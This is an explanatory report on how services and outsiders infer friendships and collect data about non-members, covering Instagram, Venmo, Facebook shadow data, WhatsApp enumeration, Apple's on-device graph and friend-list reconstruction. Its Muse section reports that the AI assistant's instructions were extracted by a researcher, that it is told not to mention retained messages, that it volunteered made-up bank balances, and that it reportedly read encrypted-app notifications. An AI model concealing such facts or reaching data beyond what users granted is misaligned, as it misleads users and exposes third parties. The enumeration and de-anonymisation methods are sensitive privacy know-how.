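In *Everything About You* (2020), Rahman and Backes tested what an attacker could learn about friendships from everything in a public Instagram post. They used about 23 million posts from Los Angeles and New York and trained a separate classifier for each kind of information. They gave more weight to rare captions and hashtags, since two people who use the same obscure hashtag are more likely to be friends than two who use a popular one. A neural network sorted the scenes in photos into 365 categories. The researchers didn't use face recognition because they assumed that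 people hiding a friendship would not post pictures of each other. To combine the results, they averaged the classifiers' probabilities, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

| Trace | AUC, Los Angeles | AUC, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in photos | 0.594 | 0.637 |
| Published friendships | 0.751 | 0.780 |
| Check-ins (walk2friends) | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Captions | 0.836 | 0.853 |
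| Hashtags | 0.855 | 0.866 |
| Captions, check-ins and published friendships | 0.928 | 0.905 |
| All five | 0.925 | 0.905 |

Combining all five traces raised the AUC from about 0.86 for the best single trace to more than 0.9, but the program did just as well without hashtags and photos. Check-ins were only moderately useful alone, but adding them to captions in Los Angeles raised the AUC from 0.836 to 0.901. Where people go and what they write about are different kinds of evidence, so using both can correct errors that come from using only one.

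Hashtags and the combined program were tested on different sets of pairs. Rahman and Backes tested each single trace only on pairs for which they had that kind of data, and fewer than a third of the friend pairs had usable hashtags. The combined program scored all the pairs, including many without usable hashtags, so its gain in practice is larger than the AUCs suggest.

Posting less offers little protection. The researchers deleted half of the posts at random, and the AUC of a program that inferred friendships from hashtags, captions and photos fell only slightly. Someone trying to hide a friendship might instead delete exactly the posts that point to the friend.

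Rahman and Backes had no list of secret friendships either, so they used friendships visible on Instagram instead. They warn that the program could mistake strangers who post about the same popular event for friends. They say favouring rare words and hashtags removes this problem, but they don't report how many such errors remained. Rare hashtags could still link two members of the same club who have never met.

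### Public payments on Venmo

A payment names both people, so an observer doesn't have to infer that they have dealt with each other. Venmo, a US payment app, shows transactions in a feed like a social network's. It also gives each user a friend list, which it often filled from phone contacts or Facebook friends. Until 2021, users could make their transactions private but not their friend lists. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the only way around this was to turn off syncing, delete friends one at a time, and keep checking for new ones the app had added.

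In May 2021, BuzzFeed News reporters found US President Joe Biden's Venmo account in less than ten minutes, using the app's search tool and other people's public friend lists. They began looking after The New York Times, according to Snopes, mentioned that the president sent money to his grandchildren through Venmo. They also found the accounts of Biden's relatives, senior White House staff and members of Congress.

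BuzzFeed News' *If You Have Venmo, Do This Now* describes harm to ordinary users. Therapists who took payments through the app exposed their clients, and victims of stalking became easier to find. Even if an outsider mistook a client for the therapist's friend, the client would still have lost their privacy.

Within weeks of the Biden story, Venmo confirmed to BuzzFeed News that users could now make their friend lists public, visible to friends only, or private. Users could also choose not to appear on other people's lists, which would otherwise still show friendships they had hidden on their own. But friend lists stayed public by default (Engadget, *Venmo now lets users hide their friends lists following Biden discovery*). Both friend lists and transactions were still public by default in July 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported on the exposed Venmo account of JD Vance, then the Republican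 candidate for vice president.

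## Can a service work out which non-members know each other?

Check-ins, posts and payments come from people who use a service, but Nora, Omar and Pia appear only in other people's address books. Horvát and colleagues tested whether those address books are enough to work out which non-members know each other.

In an interview with Cherry (2012), *Facebook can infer many things, even about people who deliberately stay away*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, one of the researchers, said the project began when Facebook emailed her colleague Fred Hamprecht, who had no account, a list of members he might know. He knew almost all of them, although they hadn't invited him personally. The team then found out that Facebook asked new members for their whole email address book, which would explain the list.

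### Turning members into non-members

To check a program's guesses, the researchers needed a list of which non-members knew each other, and nobody had one. So they took friendship networks from Facebook and pretended that some of the people in them had never joined. The networks came from five US universities in September 2005: Caltech, Princeton, Georgetown, Oklahoma and the University of North Carolina (UNC). Facebook supplied the data without names, and it covers only friendships between people at the same university. Traud, Kelsic and colleagues had already studied the same data in *Comparing Community Structure to Characteristics in Online Collegiate Social Networks* (2008).

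For each university, Horvát and colleagues chose what share of the students to treat as members (ρ) and what share of those members uploaded their contacts (α). Each upload revealed all of that member's friends among the non-members. The program was given these ties and the friendships between members, and it predicted the ties between non-members.

The researchers didn't know how people decide to join a service, so they tried five models:

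- Random: each student joins or stays out regardless of what their friends do.
- Ego networks: some students join at random and bring all their friends with them.
- Random walk: membership passes from one student to a random friend, and starts again elsewhere when it reaches someone who has already joined.
- Depth-first: membership passes from friend to friend in long chains that begin with a single student.
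- Breadth-first: all of the first member's friends join, then all of their friends, and so on.

### Fifteen numbers for each pair

The program considered only pairs of non-members who had at least one member friend in common, so in the seven-person example it would never predict that Nora and Pia know each other.

For each pair, it computed 15 numbers from the ties the service could see. For Nora and Omar they would be:

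| What the program measures | Nora–Omar |
|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 2 |
| Common neighbours ÷ the smaller degree of the two | 2/3 |
| Common neighbours ÷ the larger degree | 2/3 |
| Common neighbours ÷ everyone tied to either (Jaccard) | 2/4 |
| Average degree of the common neighbours | 4.5 |
| How often two people tied to a common neighbour are tied to each other | 0.58 |
| Ties among the common neighbours (number, and share of those possible) | 1 of 1 |
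| Ties among people tied to only one of the pair (number and share) | 0 of 1 |
| Ties between those people and the common neighbours (number and share) | 3 of 4 |
| Ties among everyone tied to either (number and share) | 4 of 6 |
| Paths of length three | 5 |

The program divides the number of common neighbours in three ways because any single way can mislead. Pia's only known tie is to Dev, who also has Omar's number, so dividing by the smaller degree gives Omar and Pia the maximum score of 1. Dividing by the larger degree gives 1/3.

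Friendships among the members connected to two non-members help show whether the two belong to the same circle. Ana and Ben are friends, so Nora and Omar may well have met through them. If Ana and Ben were strangers, they might know Nora and Omar from separate parts of their lives. Zweig told Cherry that the program learned, for example, that two non-members very probably know each other if they share at least five member friends and about half of the possible friendships among those five exist.

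A random forest learned such rules from four universities and predicted the ties at the fifth. The researchers gave it 1,200 tied pairs from each of the four, and each decision tree learned from equal numbers of tied and untied pairs. They tested it on a separate university because pairs from the same network share people and ties, which can make a program look better than it is.

A real service would also have no known ties between non-members to learn from. It could get around this as the researchers did, by treating some of its members as if they had never joined.

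### About 40% of the guesses were right

*You are who knows you*, a companion paper by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, reports an AUC above 0.85 at every university except Caltech when at least half of the students were members and at least 40% of members uploaded their contacts. This held for all the joining models except breadth-first.

The researchers measured accuracy by allowing the program exactly as many guesses as there were real ties among the pairs it considered. With the same shares of members and uploads, at least 40% of the guesses were right at UNC, Georgetown and Oklahoma, except under the breadth-first and depth-first models. Since there were as many guesses as ties, the program also found at least 40% of the ties in these cases.

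According to Communications of the ACM, any two people in the data had about a 2% chance of knowing each other. Heidelberg University's *What Online Social Networks May Know about Non-members* (2012) therefore describes the result as a 20-fold improvement on guessing. At that 2% rate, 200 out of 10,000 pairs would know each other. The program would name 200 pairs, getting 80 right and 120 wrong, and would miss the other 120 pairs who know each other.

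Despite the 40% figure, the program in this example would classify 97.6% of the 10,000 pairs correctly, but a program that predicted no ties at all would get 98%.

The 2% is a rough figure. Outside one of the five universities, the data had between one tie for every 5,000 untied pairs and one for every 33, depending on who joined and who uploaded. A service would have to estimate the number of ties before deciding how many guesses to make. If it estimated too high, it would go further down the list, where the guesses are usually worse.

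### More members and more uploads

In general, the predictions improved as more students joined and more members uploaded their contacts, because the service could then see more of the ties. In the random joining model, where a fraction ρ of students are members and a fraction α of members upload their contacts, both people in a friendship are members with probability ρ². With probability 2ρ(1 − ρ)α, only one is a member and that member has uploaded their contacts. The sum of these probabilities is the share of all ties that the service can see.

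If two non-members have 20 mutual friends, each friend reveals the connection only by joining and uploading, which has probability ρα. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ρα)^20.

| Students who join | Members who upload | Ties the service sees | Ties between two non-members | Mutual friends it sees, out of 20 | Chance it sees at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 81% | 1 | 64% |
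| 50% | 10% | 30% | 25% | 1 | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 4% | 8 | over 99.9% |

As membership grows, fewer ties between non-members remain to be guessed, but the service has more evidence about each remaining tie, so a non-member becomes more exposed without doing anything. Uploading contacts matters as much as joining for revealing mutual friends, but new members also add friendships with other members, which the program uses too.

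Zweig told Cherry that a service with only 5% or 10% of a population could not do much, and that the method needs about 50% or 60%. But the population can be small. A service that few adults use could still have most of the students at one university and make good guesses about the rest. Horvát and colleagues considered 50% a cautious figure for uploads to Facebook at the time, but their evidence was an informal survey of 100 members.

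Breadth-first joining was an exception to the general pattern. Horvát (2013) reports in her thesis, *Modelling and inferring connections in complex networks*, that accuracy under this model was highest when about half of the students were members. Breadth-first joining creates a solid block of members around one student, so the service may learn little about people further away. Horvát and colleagues found that a service learns more about the wider network if at least some people join independently of their friends.

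### Why Caltech was hard to predict

Programs trained on other universities' networks did badly on Caltech's, and programs trained on Caltech's did worst on all the others. Horvát and colleagues attribute this to the size and density of Caltech's network. According to Traud and colleagues, Caltech's main network had 762 people, while the other four had between 6,575 and 18,158. About 5.7% of all possible friendships existed at Caltech, compared with 0.5% to 1.4% elsewhere.

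Having friends in common is weaker evidence of friendship in a small, dense network like Caltech's. If friendships formed at random, two people with *k* friends each in a network of *N* people would have about *k*²/*N* friends in common. That is 2.5 for Caltech, where the average student had 44 friends, but 0.4 for UNC and 0.6 for Oklahoma, the two easiest networks to predict. Applying a rule learned from UNC to Caltech could therefore misclassify ordinary classmates as friends.

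Apart from Caltech, the program transferred well between universities. When half of the students were members and half of the members uploaded, training at one university and testing at another gave about the same AUC as training and testing at the same one. A service might therefore need good data on only one community to make guesses about similar ones.

### How realistic were the non-members?

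All the "non-members" in the experiment were Facebook users. Zweig told Cherry that almost 80% of students at the five universities had joined, so the students who had not joined were missing from the data. Horvát and colleagues reply that two earlier studies found that student members and non-members differed in age, ethnicity and gender, but not in life satisfaction, social trust or concern about privacy. They acknowledge that neither study directly measured how sociable the two groups were.

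That doesn't test whether members and non-members have different patterns of friendship, which is the most important difference because the program relies on who knows whom. Two people can be equally satisfied with life and have very different circles of friends. He and colleagues cite research in which missing friendships often involved outliers with few connections to the rest of their group. If real non-members resemble those outliers, they would share fewer friends with members, and their friendships would be harder to predict.

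The experiment also used Facebook friendships in place of email contacts. Horvát and colleagues defend this by arguing that both kinds of network have high clustering, a few people with very many ties, and a tendency for well-connected people to know each other. Traud and colleagues' analysis of the five Facebook networks did find high clustering, which matters most for a program that looks for mutual friends. But extremely popular students were rarer than the argument implies, and well-connected students at UNC and Caltech were not especially likely to be friends with each other.

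Each upload in the experiment was also a perfect list of the member's friends among the non-members. Real address books are messier, so the task was probably easier than it would be in practice. However, the experiment counted two students as strangers if they knew each other but had not connected on Facebook, so some of the guesses marked wrong may have been right.

The program also ignored ties between non-members who had no visible friend in common. It therefore found 40% of the ties it could consider, but a smaller share of all ties between non-members. If it had ignored one tie in ten, for example, it would have found 36% of the total.

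Horvát and colleagues also point out that they used only the ties, while a service often has data on its members' ages, locations and messaging habits. They expect such data to improve the guesses, because people of similar ages are more likely to know each other. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians face a version of this problem when they survey some of the people in a community. They learn all the ties of the people they surveyed, but none of the ties among everyone else. They call this egocentric sampling. The service is in the same position if every member uploads a complete address book.

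Wu, Levina and Zhu (2018), in *Link prediction for egocentrically sampled networks*, tried to fill the gap by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most ties. Suppose a town has two circles. People in the same circle know each other with probability 0.6, and people in different circles with probability 0.1. If Nora and Omar each know about 60% of the members in the first circle and 10% of those in the second, both probably belong to the first. If they do, they know each other with probability 0.6. Unlike the random forest, this method can score a pair with no common neighbour, such as Nora and Pia.

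The calculation doesn't require anyone to identify the circles. Let P₁₁ be a table of the probabilities of ties between members, and P₁₂ a table of those between members and non-members. If the members' ties already contain every pattern found in the whole population, the probabilities for pairs of non-members are

P₂₂ = P₁₂ᵀ P₁₁⁺ P₁₂

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ⁺ is a generalised form of matrix inverse. In practice the service sees only whether each tie exists, so it has to estimate the probabilities first. It does this by keeping the strongest patterns in the data and discarding the rest as noise.

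Wu and colleagues tested their method on friendships in a student residence, a survey of adolescents, and votes in Wikipedia administrator elections. They sampled between 5% and 50% of the people in each network. Their method had a higher AUC than the alternatives they tried, particularly when the sample was small.

Chan and Li (2023) proved in *Fitting Low-rank Models on Egocentrically Sampled Partial Networks* that, under certain conditions, a closely related method recovers the missing probabilities with ever smaller relative error as the network grows. In one case they worked out, the sample can be a shrinking share of a population of size *N*, but the number of people sampled must grow faster than *N*^(4/5).

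The proof doesn't require the sampled people to be chosen at random, which weakens the objection that people who join a service differ from those who don't. But every pattern among the non-members must also appear among the members. If a whole circle of friends stays off the service, the method has no members to learn that circle's patterns from.

None of these experiments used real non-members, and no published test seems to have done so. David Garcia's later work with Friendster data, which Larry Greenemeier describes in Scientific American, inferred traits of non-members and not the ties between them. Zweig told Communications of the ACM that she knew of no social network that made such predictions.

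Zweig pointed out to Cherry that a service could test its guesses by waiting for non-members to join. If it had guessed that Nora and Omar knew each other, and both later signed up and became friends there, it would know it had been right. But this test would not show how accurate its guesses are about people who never join.

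## What have companies been shown to record about people who never signed up?

Companies have kept contact details of people without accounts, and Meta has instructed its AI assistant to keep notes on such people. Nobody seems to have documented a service guessing that two non-members know each other. Horvát and colleagues tested what a service could infer from address books, but only the companies can see what they have stored. Outsiders have learned about these records from a software bug, odd friend suggestions and testimony to the US Congress. More recently, researchers and reporters have read the instructions and databases behind AI features.

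### The Facebook bug

On 21 June 2013, Facebook announced that a bug had exposed the email addresses or phone numbers of up to six million users. The bug affected Download Your Information, a tool that gives users an archive of their own account. If they had uploaded an address book, the archive could include phone numbers and email addresses they had never had. *Facebook Security Bug Exposes Account Information of 6 Million Users* (Stern, 2013) gives the example of Mark, who uploads one of Karen's email addresses and gets back a second one that another of her friends had uploaded. Truthdig's *Facebook Reveals User Information Exposed in Data Breach* reports that the exposure lasted about a year and that Facebook fixed the bug within 24 hours of discovering it.

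Facebook had combined the contact details on purpose, and the mistake was showing them to users. In an email to affected users, reproduced in Packet Storm's *Facebook Math of the Aftermath*, the company said it matched uploaded contacts with other people's contact details so that it could suggest friends and send fewer invitations.

Packet Storm, a security website that had helped report the bug, illustrated how far this could go with an invented example. In it, Dan has joined Facebook with one email address but has not given it a phone number.

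| Who uploads a contact card for Dan | Details on the card | What Eve can then download |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, a friend | Main email, dating-site email, first phone number | Nothing yet |
| Eve, a stranger | Main email, copied from Dan's blog | Dating-site email, first phone number |
| Frank, a colleague | First phone number, second phone number, two confidential emails | Nothing more yet |
| Eve again | First phone number | Second phone number, two confidential emails |

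Alice's and Frank's cards share only one phone number, but that is enough to combine all six details into a single record. Eve then looks up the second number in an online directory and finds Dan's home address.

Combining cards like this can also produce errors. For example, a service could treat two flatmates as one person if their cards list the same landline. Stern reports that Facebook thought some of the exposed details might be inaccurate.

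Packet Storm compared Facebook's notices with its own test data. Facebook had told one person about one exposed email address when four details had leaked, and another about three details out of seven. Facebook replied that it had left out details it couldn't confirm belonged to the user. This was a reasonable way to avoid telling users about someone else's number, but it meant the notices understated what had leaked.

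The bug also exposed details of people who had no Facebook account. When Packet Storm asked about them, Facebook said it had neither contacted them nor reported their information, because contacting them could disclose more. Packet Storm called this a weak argument, since Facebook already hid most of each address in its notices to users. Facebook's answer is strong evidence that it stored non-members' contact details, but not that it had inferred anything about their friendships.

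Facebook played down the harm. It said that in almost all cases only one person had seen a given number or address, that this person was probably an acquaintance, and that it had no evidence of malicious use. But someone may have changed their number to get away from an acquaintance, who would have had more reason than a stranger to look for the new one.

According to Packet Storm (2013), Facebook held that uploaded details belonged to the person who uploaded them. On that view, if Ana uploaded Nora's number, Ana could delete it but Nora could not. Packet Storm proposed that Facebook delete any details that matched no user within a week. Facebook declined to comment on the proposal.

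### People You May Know

Facebook's friend suggestions, called People You May Know, also hinted at what it had stored. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported for Fusion that Facebook had suggested a psychiatrist's patients to one another as friends. This may have happened because several patients uploaded phone contacts that included the psychiatrist's number, which would have given them a common neighbour. In 2017 Hill reported for Gizmodo on a man who had secretly donated sperm to a couple and later found their child among his suggestions.

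Hill attributed many such cases to contact details other people had uploaded. Facebook said that the suggestions drew on many signals, including mutual friends and imported contacts, and that it did not create hidden profiles of people who had never joined.

You can't tell from a strange friend suggestion which data produced it. Facebook shows so many suggestions that some will look uncanny by chance, and people remember those and forget the rest. Facebook also emailed Fred Hamprecht, who had no account, a list of people he knew. That list is better evidence about non-members, because it probably came from other people's uploads.

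At a US House committee hearing in April 2018, Congressman Ben Ray Luján asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about data on people who had never joined Facebook. Zuckerberg confirmed that the company collected such data and said it did so for security, to stop outsiders from scraping information in bulk. He also said he was not familiar with the term "shadow profile".

That answer confirmed that Facebook collected data on non-members, but not what the data included. Security can't be the only reason for the collection, because Facebook said in a 2013 email that it matched uploaded contacts for friend suggestions and invitations.

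### How outsiders can list a service's users

When Ana uploads her contacts to a messaging app, the app shows her which of them have accounts. The service normally can't tell whether a number came from an address book or from a program that generates numbers, so an outsider can find out who uses the service by submitting every plausible phone number. Security researchers call this enumeration.

Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tried this on all of WhatsApp, which Meta owns. International phone numbers can have up to 15 digits, so they first had to narrow down the possibilities. They used a public library of national number formats to generate 646 billion possible mobile numbers for 245 countries. Most of these were in Austria and Indonesia, so they limited those two countries to ranges that operators use. They also added old-format numbers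 for Brazil and Mexico, which left 63 billion numbers to check.

They then sent the numbers to WhatsApp's servers through an unofficial program instead of the ordinary app. They could check about 7,000 numbers a second in each session and ran up to five sessions at once, or more than 100 million numbers an hour. At that rate, checking 63 billion numbers takes less than four weeks. A research team in 2021 had needed 34 days to check 50.5 million US numbers, so the new method was over 1,600 times as fast.

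About one in 18 numbers had an account, 3.5 billion in total. For each account, the researchers could also get the public keys that WhatsApp uses for encryption and, where the user's settings allowed it, a profile picture and a short "about" text. About 57% of accounts had a public picture. The researchers downloaded 77 million pictures for North American numbers, ran face detection on a random sample of 500,000, and found a recognisable face in about two thirds of them. An attacker could use a collection like this to look up a stranger's phone number from a photo.

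Just having a WhatsApp account can be dangerous where the government bans the app. Gegenhuber and colleagues found 2.3 million accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million with numbers from Myanmar. They found 59 million in Iran, shortly before the government lifted its ban in December 2024.

The queries returned no contact lists, so the researchers did not learn who knew whom. They could tell whether Nora had a WhatsApp account but not whether Ana had her number. The only thing they could learn about a non-member was that the person had no account.

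Meta took almost a year to start working with the researchers. In September 2024, they first reported that WhatsApp's servers had few limits on repeated requests. In March 2025, they reported the specific risk of enumeration, and Meta marked that report as a duplicate. In April, they reported that they had carried out enumeration at scale. Meta closed that report as "not applicable" but looked at it again after the researchers reopened it. In late August, days before the researchers planned to publish, Meta asked them to wait and began working with them.

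By early October 2025 the researchers had confirmed that the fix worked. WhatsApp now estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up over time and limits the total. This lets someone look up the same 200 friends every day but stops a program from looking up millions of strangers. WhatsApp also limits how many public profile pictures and "about" texts one user can retrieve.

In a statement published by the University of Vienna, WhatsApp's vice president of engineering, Nitin Gupta, described the data as basic information that was already public. He said WhatsApp had been working on new defences against scraping and had found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. The lack of evidence is limited reassurance, because Meta had not stopped the researchers, who sent every query from one university server without trying to hide it.

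### A page for every person in a user's life

An AI assistant that reads a user's messages can learn much more about non-members than an address book contains. Meta launched such an assistant, Muse, in the United States in September 2026 (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*). Users can give Muse access to their email and other accounts, and it can carry out tasks such as sending emails and booking travel. Meta (2026) advertised that Muse could remember friends' dietary restrictions when it sent out dinner invitations.

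In October, WIRED and TIME reported on Meta's internal instructions for Muse. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, had extracted the instructions and shared them with WIRED. The instructions call for a "page for every person in the user's life", updated about once an hour, according to *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026).

Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) lists the headings that WIRED found: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. If Ana used Muse, the Facts and History sections of her page on Nora might cover Nora's job, her birthday and a holiday they took together. The relationship and In common might describe how close they are and what interests they share. Open Threads could record that Nora is looking for a flat, and Strengthening could suggest that Ana ask her how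 the search is going.

TIME read Muse's instructions, and its article *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that the agent keeps pages on people the user has mentioned in chats or who come up in messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how people met, what they have argued about, and "tensions and alliances" within the user's social group. Some of these people don't use Muse, and *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that there is no way to opt out.

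This could make the predictions in the previous section unnecessary. From address books, a service could only estimate how likely it was that Nora and Omar knew each other. If Ana wrote in an email that Omar was driving Nora to the airport, Muse could record that they knew each other, without needing a second member's contacts or any known ties to learn from.

A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings, and said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users control how much access it has. Users can also tell Muse to forget things. Ana can use these controls, but Nora can't. Even when a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the chat, and TIME found that Meta instructs Muse not to mention this.

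TIME reported that Muse had 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads in early October. If Muse had written pages on 20 people for each user, it would have had 80 million pages, though many would have been about the same people. By 21 November, the app had more than 10 million downloads (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). Muse has since launched in the UK, where data regulators are watching it (TechRadar, *Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products*).

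The instructions are good evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but they don't show what the finished pages contain or how often they are right. Tech Times UK reports that Meta tells Muse to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank. Complaints from Meta employees, first reported by Reuters and described by Ma, suggest that Muse doesn't always do this. One employee was chatting about fishing when Muse mentioned two bank balances unprompted. A member of Meta's AI team attributed messages like this to hallucination, meaning the model had made up the information.

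Those were unprompted messages to users, and employees had different versions of Muse from the public, so the complaints don't show that the pages contain similar errors. If the pages do, Nora is worse off than Ana, who can at least read what Muse has written and correct it.

Another employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She didn't remember giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague said Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default, while a Meta spokesperson said users must opt in. Encryption protects a message only while it travels between phones. If Nora messages Ana on Signal and the text appears in a notification, an assistant that can read Ana's notifications can read it.

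### Who can see the pages?

Facebook combined what different users had uploaded about the same person, but Muse is supposed to keep each user's data separate. Meta runs each user's Muse on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud, and says no other user's agent can reach it. If Ana, Ben and Carla all used Muse, there would be three separate pages on Nora, and each agent could read only its own user's page. Meta also says it does not share the data with its advertising systems.

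The separation has some limits. TIME found that Meta instructs Muse agents to pass on lessons from their work, such as when reminders are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta confirmed that it uses the lessons to improve the product. It may also use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they opt out.

Separate machines also protect people only if the software that keeps them apart works. Wilkins, citing 404 Media, reports that Meta's engineers rushed shortly before launch to fix a flaw that could have let users break into the database behind Muse.

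Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not read the data. That version was not yet available when TIME published its report. It would prevent Meta's staff from reading the page about Nora, but Ana's Muse would still keep that page.

OpenAI's contact import collects far less, storing coded phone numbers without names. That doesn't cover anything Ana might tell ChatGPT about Nora in conversation.

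### The graph on a Mac

Apple uses the user's own computer to build a graph of people. *Anatomy of Apple's Personal Knowledge Graph*, published in October 2026 by the security research group Eighth Rank, describes two background programs that have come with every Mac since macOS 13 in 2022. They work out who the user knows, how those people are related to the user and to each other, and how the user communicates with them. Apple's built-in manual describes the result only as a general-purpose knowledge graph representing the device and the user.

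The main database stores each fact as a subject, a predicate (the kind of relationship) and an object, as in the simplified example "Ana – has friend – Nora". The object can be another person, which makes the fact a tie, or a value such as a phone number. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and a time. These details distinguish a relationship that Ana typed into her contacts from one that the software guessed.

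Eighth Rank counted 181 classes of entity, such as people, apps and events, and 278 predicates. Forty-six of the classes are types of relationship. The database can describe all of these, but an individual Mac may hold only some of them.

The information comes from many parts of the system:

- contacts, calendar events and the people invited to them
- faces in photos, and who appears in photos together
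- Family Sharing, including each family member's age
- the emergency contact in the user's medical details
- contacts and events that Apple's software finds in emails and messages
- a log of who communicated with whom, when and in which app, without the content

Eighth Rank also found a record format that lists people by name, phone number and email address, along with a start and end time. It looks designed to log who was physically near the user, but the researchers never saw any data in it.

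The software also infers kinship, which Eighth Rank says Apple has not documented. A graph that includes kinship could record that Nora is Omar's sister, even if neither of them has ever used the Mac.

### What changes when the graph stays on the device

Nobody combines the address books. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each have a Mac that holds information only about its owner's friends and contacts. The table compares the data available to each computer with the data available to the service.

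| Where the graph is | Ties it contains, out of 11 | Common neighbours of Nora and Omar |
|---|---|---|
| The service | 11 | Ana and Ben |
| Ana's Mac | 4 | Ana |
| Ben's Mac | 5 | Ben |
| Carla's Mac | 3 | Omar is missing |
| Dev's Mac | 3 | Nora is missing |

On Ana's Mac, the methods that work on a large social graph can't show which of her contacts are likely to know each other. Every pair of contacts has exactly one common neighbour, Ana, so counting common neighbours gives Nora and Omar the same score as any other two people she knows. More elaborate formulas also give every pair the same score, because all her contacts have identical positions in the graph.

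If Nora and Omar keep appearing in the same photos or accepting the same calendar invitations, software on the Mac can still infer a tie between them without any data about Ben's contacts. Keeping data on the device prevents inferences that depend on many people's data, but the software can still make inferences that a single person's photos and messages support.

If the graph never leaves Ana's Mac, Apple can't use it to suggest Nora to Ben or to recognise Nora when she opens an account, and someone who broke into Apple's servers wouldn't find it. Nora still won't know about the entry and can't correct or delete it.

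Anyone who can read Ana's files may be able to read the graph too. Eighth Rank found that macOS stores it without separate encryption, in a folder that other programs can open only if the user has granted them full disk access. The communication log also includes data from the user's other devices, so "on the device" can mean on more than one.

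## Can hidden friend lists and anonymised graphs be recovered?

A company that runs a service already has its social graph, but an outsider may have only some public friend lists or a copy of the graph without names. Researchers have recovered a large share of ties from each, but the results depend heavily on how many ties a person has and what else the attacker knows.

### Rebuilding a hidden list from open ones

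If Carla hides her friend list, her friendships with Ana and Ben still appear on their lists. Checking every open list on a large service would take far too long, so an outsider has to work out whose lists to read. Comments and photo tags can provide a start. Suppose Ana has commented on one of Carla's public photos. The outsider opens Ana's list and finds Carla there, which confirms the friendship. Ana's list also leads to Ben, whose list includes Carla too. Ben's list leads to Dev, but Carla isn't on Dev's list. The search stops there, having found both of Carla's friends on the service.

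Ruan, Yue and Wang (2013), in *Unveiling Privacy Setting Breaches in Online Social Networks*, tested this kind of search on Facebook. They collected the public information of about 300,000 users, starting from 50 graduate students at one institution and working outwards. Of these, 37.8% hid their friend lists. Most of that group (22.4% of all users) also hid their posts and photos, so the search could not start unless the outsider already knew one of their friends. The other 15.4% left some posts or photos visible. The researchers examined 330 such users. About 90 revealed no friends, but more than half revealed more than five.

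Ruan and colleagues tested how many friends the search would find by treating open friend lists as hidden. They picked the starting friends at random.

| Starting friends | Friends found in one step | Friends found in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | about 25% | about 70% |
| 10 | about 35% | about 80% |

The one-step figures are for people with more than 100 friends. For people with fewer, starting from five friends revealed most of the rest in a single step.

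The search can find many friends because most of a person's friends are connected through one another. On average, the largest connected group contained more than 85% of a user's friends. The search misses a friend who knows none of the others, and that may be the friend the user wanted to hide.

An outsider can confirm a friend whose list is open, because that list names the target. If the friend's list is hidden too, the outsider has to guess. Ruan and colleagues ranked people with hidden lists by how many confirmed friends they shared with the target, and counted the top quarter as friends. With these guesses included, they recovered more than 70% of a person's friends on average.

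That figure may be too high for people who actually hide their lists. Ruan and colleagues speculate that such people are also choosier about their friends, and argue that this wouldn't make the search harder. But their friends may also be more private, which would hide many of the lists the search relies on. People who comment on someone's photos may also come from a single circle, unlike friends picked at random.

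The search also requires opening many profiles. If the target and all their friends have *f* friends each, and there are *m* ties among the target's friends, it may have to check about *f* + *f*² − 2*m* people. For someone with 100 friends, 14% of whom know each other (the Facebook figure from 2011), that is about 8,700 profiles. Limiting how many profiles one visitor can open would slow the search considerably. An option to stay off other people's friend lists, like Venmo's, would block it, because the target would not appear on any open list.

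### Mutual friends and friend suggestions

Some services show users which friends they share with another person. If an outsider, Eve, befriends Ana, and Carla's profile then lists Ana as a mutual friend, Eve learns that Ana and Carla are friends. With each new friend she makes, Eve can check whether that person is also Carla's friend. Ruan and colleagues mention earlier research in which the attacker befriended the target before using this display. They object that a friend can probably read the target's whole friend list anyway.

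Friend suggestions can leak ties in a similar way. *Practical privacy preserving friend recommendations on social networks* (2018), a paper from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes an attacker who creates fake accounts, connects them to the target and watches whom the service suggests. The suggestions draw on the target's friends, so they can reveal who those friends are. A suggestion is weaker evidence than a list of mutual friends, because the service may have made it for another reason.

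### What eight friends per person give away

In September 2007, Facebook began showing a short public profile of each user to visitors who weren't logged in. It included the user's name, photo and ten of their friends. At first, Facebook picked new friends at random for each request, so anyone who kept reloading the page would eventually see them all. According to *Eight Friends Are Enough* (Bonneau, Anderson and colleagues, 2009), collecting a list of 100 friends would take about 65 requests on average, with eight friends per page.

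In January 2009, Facebook cut the number of friends it displayed to eight, and the selection now appeared to depend on the visitor's internet address. Bonneau and colleagues could still download about 250,000 profiles a day with one desktop computer. Users could opt out, but few did. One of the researchers wrote in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Facebook Giving a Bit Too Much Away* that only three of his more than 500 friends had.

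Showing eight friends per person reveals only a small share of the ties. If two friends have 100 friends each, and Facebook picks eight of them at random for each profile, the chance that at least one of the two profiles shows their tie is 1 − (1 − 8/100)² = 15%. But Bonneau and colleagues took the friendships of 18,273 students at Harvard and 15,043 at Stanford, kept eight random friends for each student, and found that this sample preserved much of the graph's overall shape. From the sample, they chose 100 Harvard accounts that, together with their friends, covered 62.1% of the network. Choosing from the complete graph raised this to only 65.2%. An attacker could therefore use the public profiles to decide which accounts to break into.

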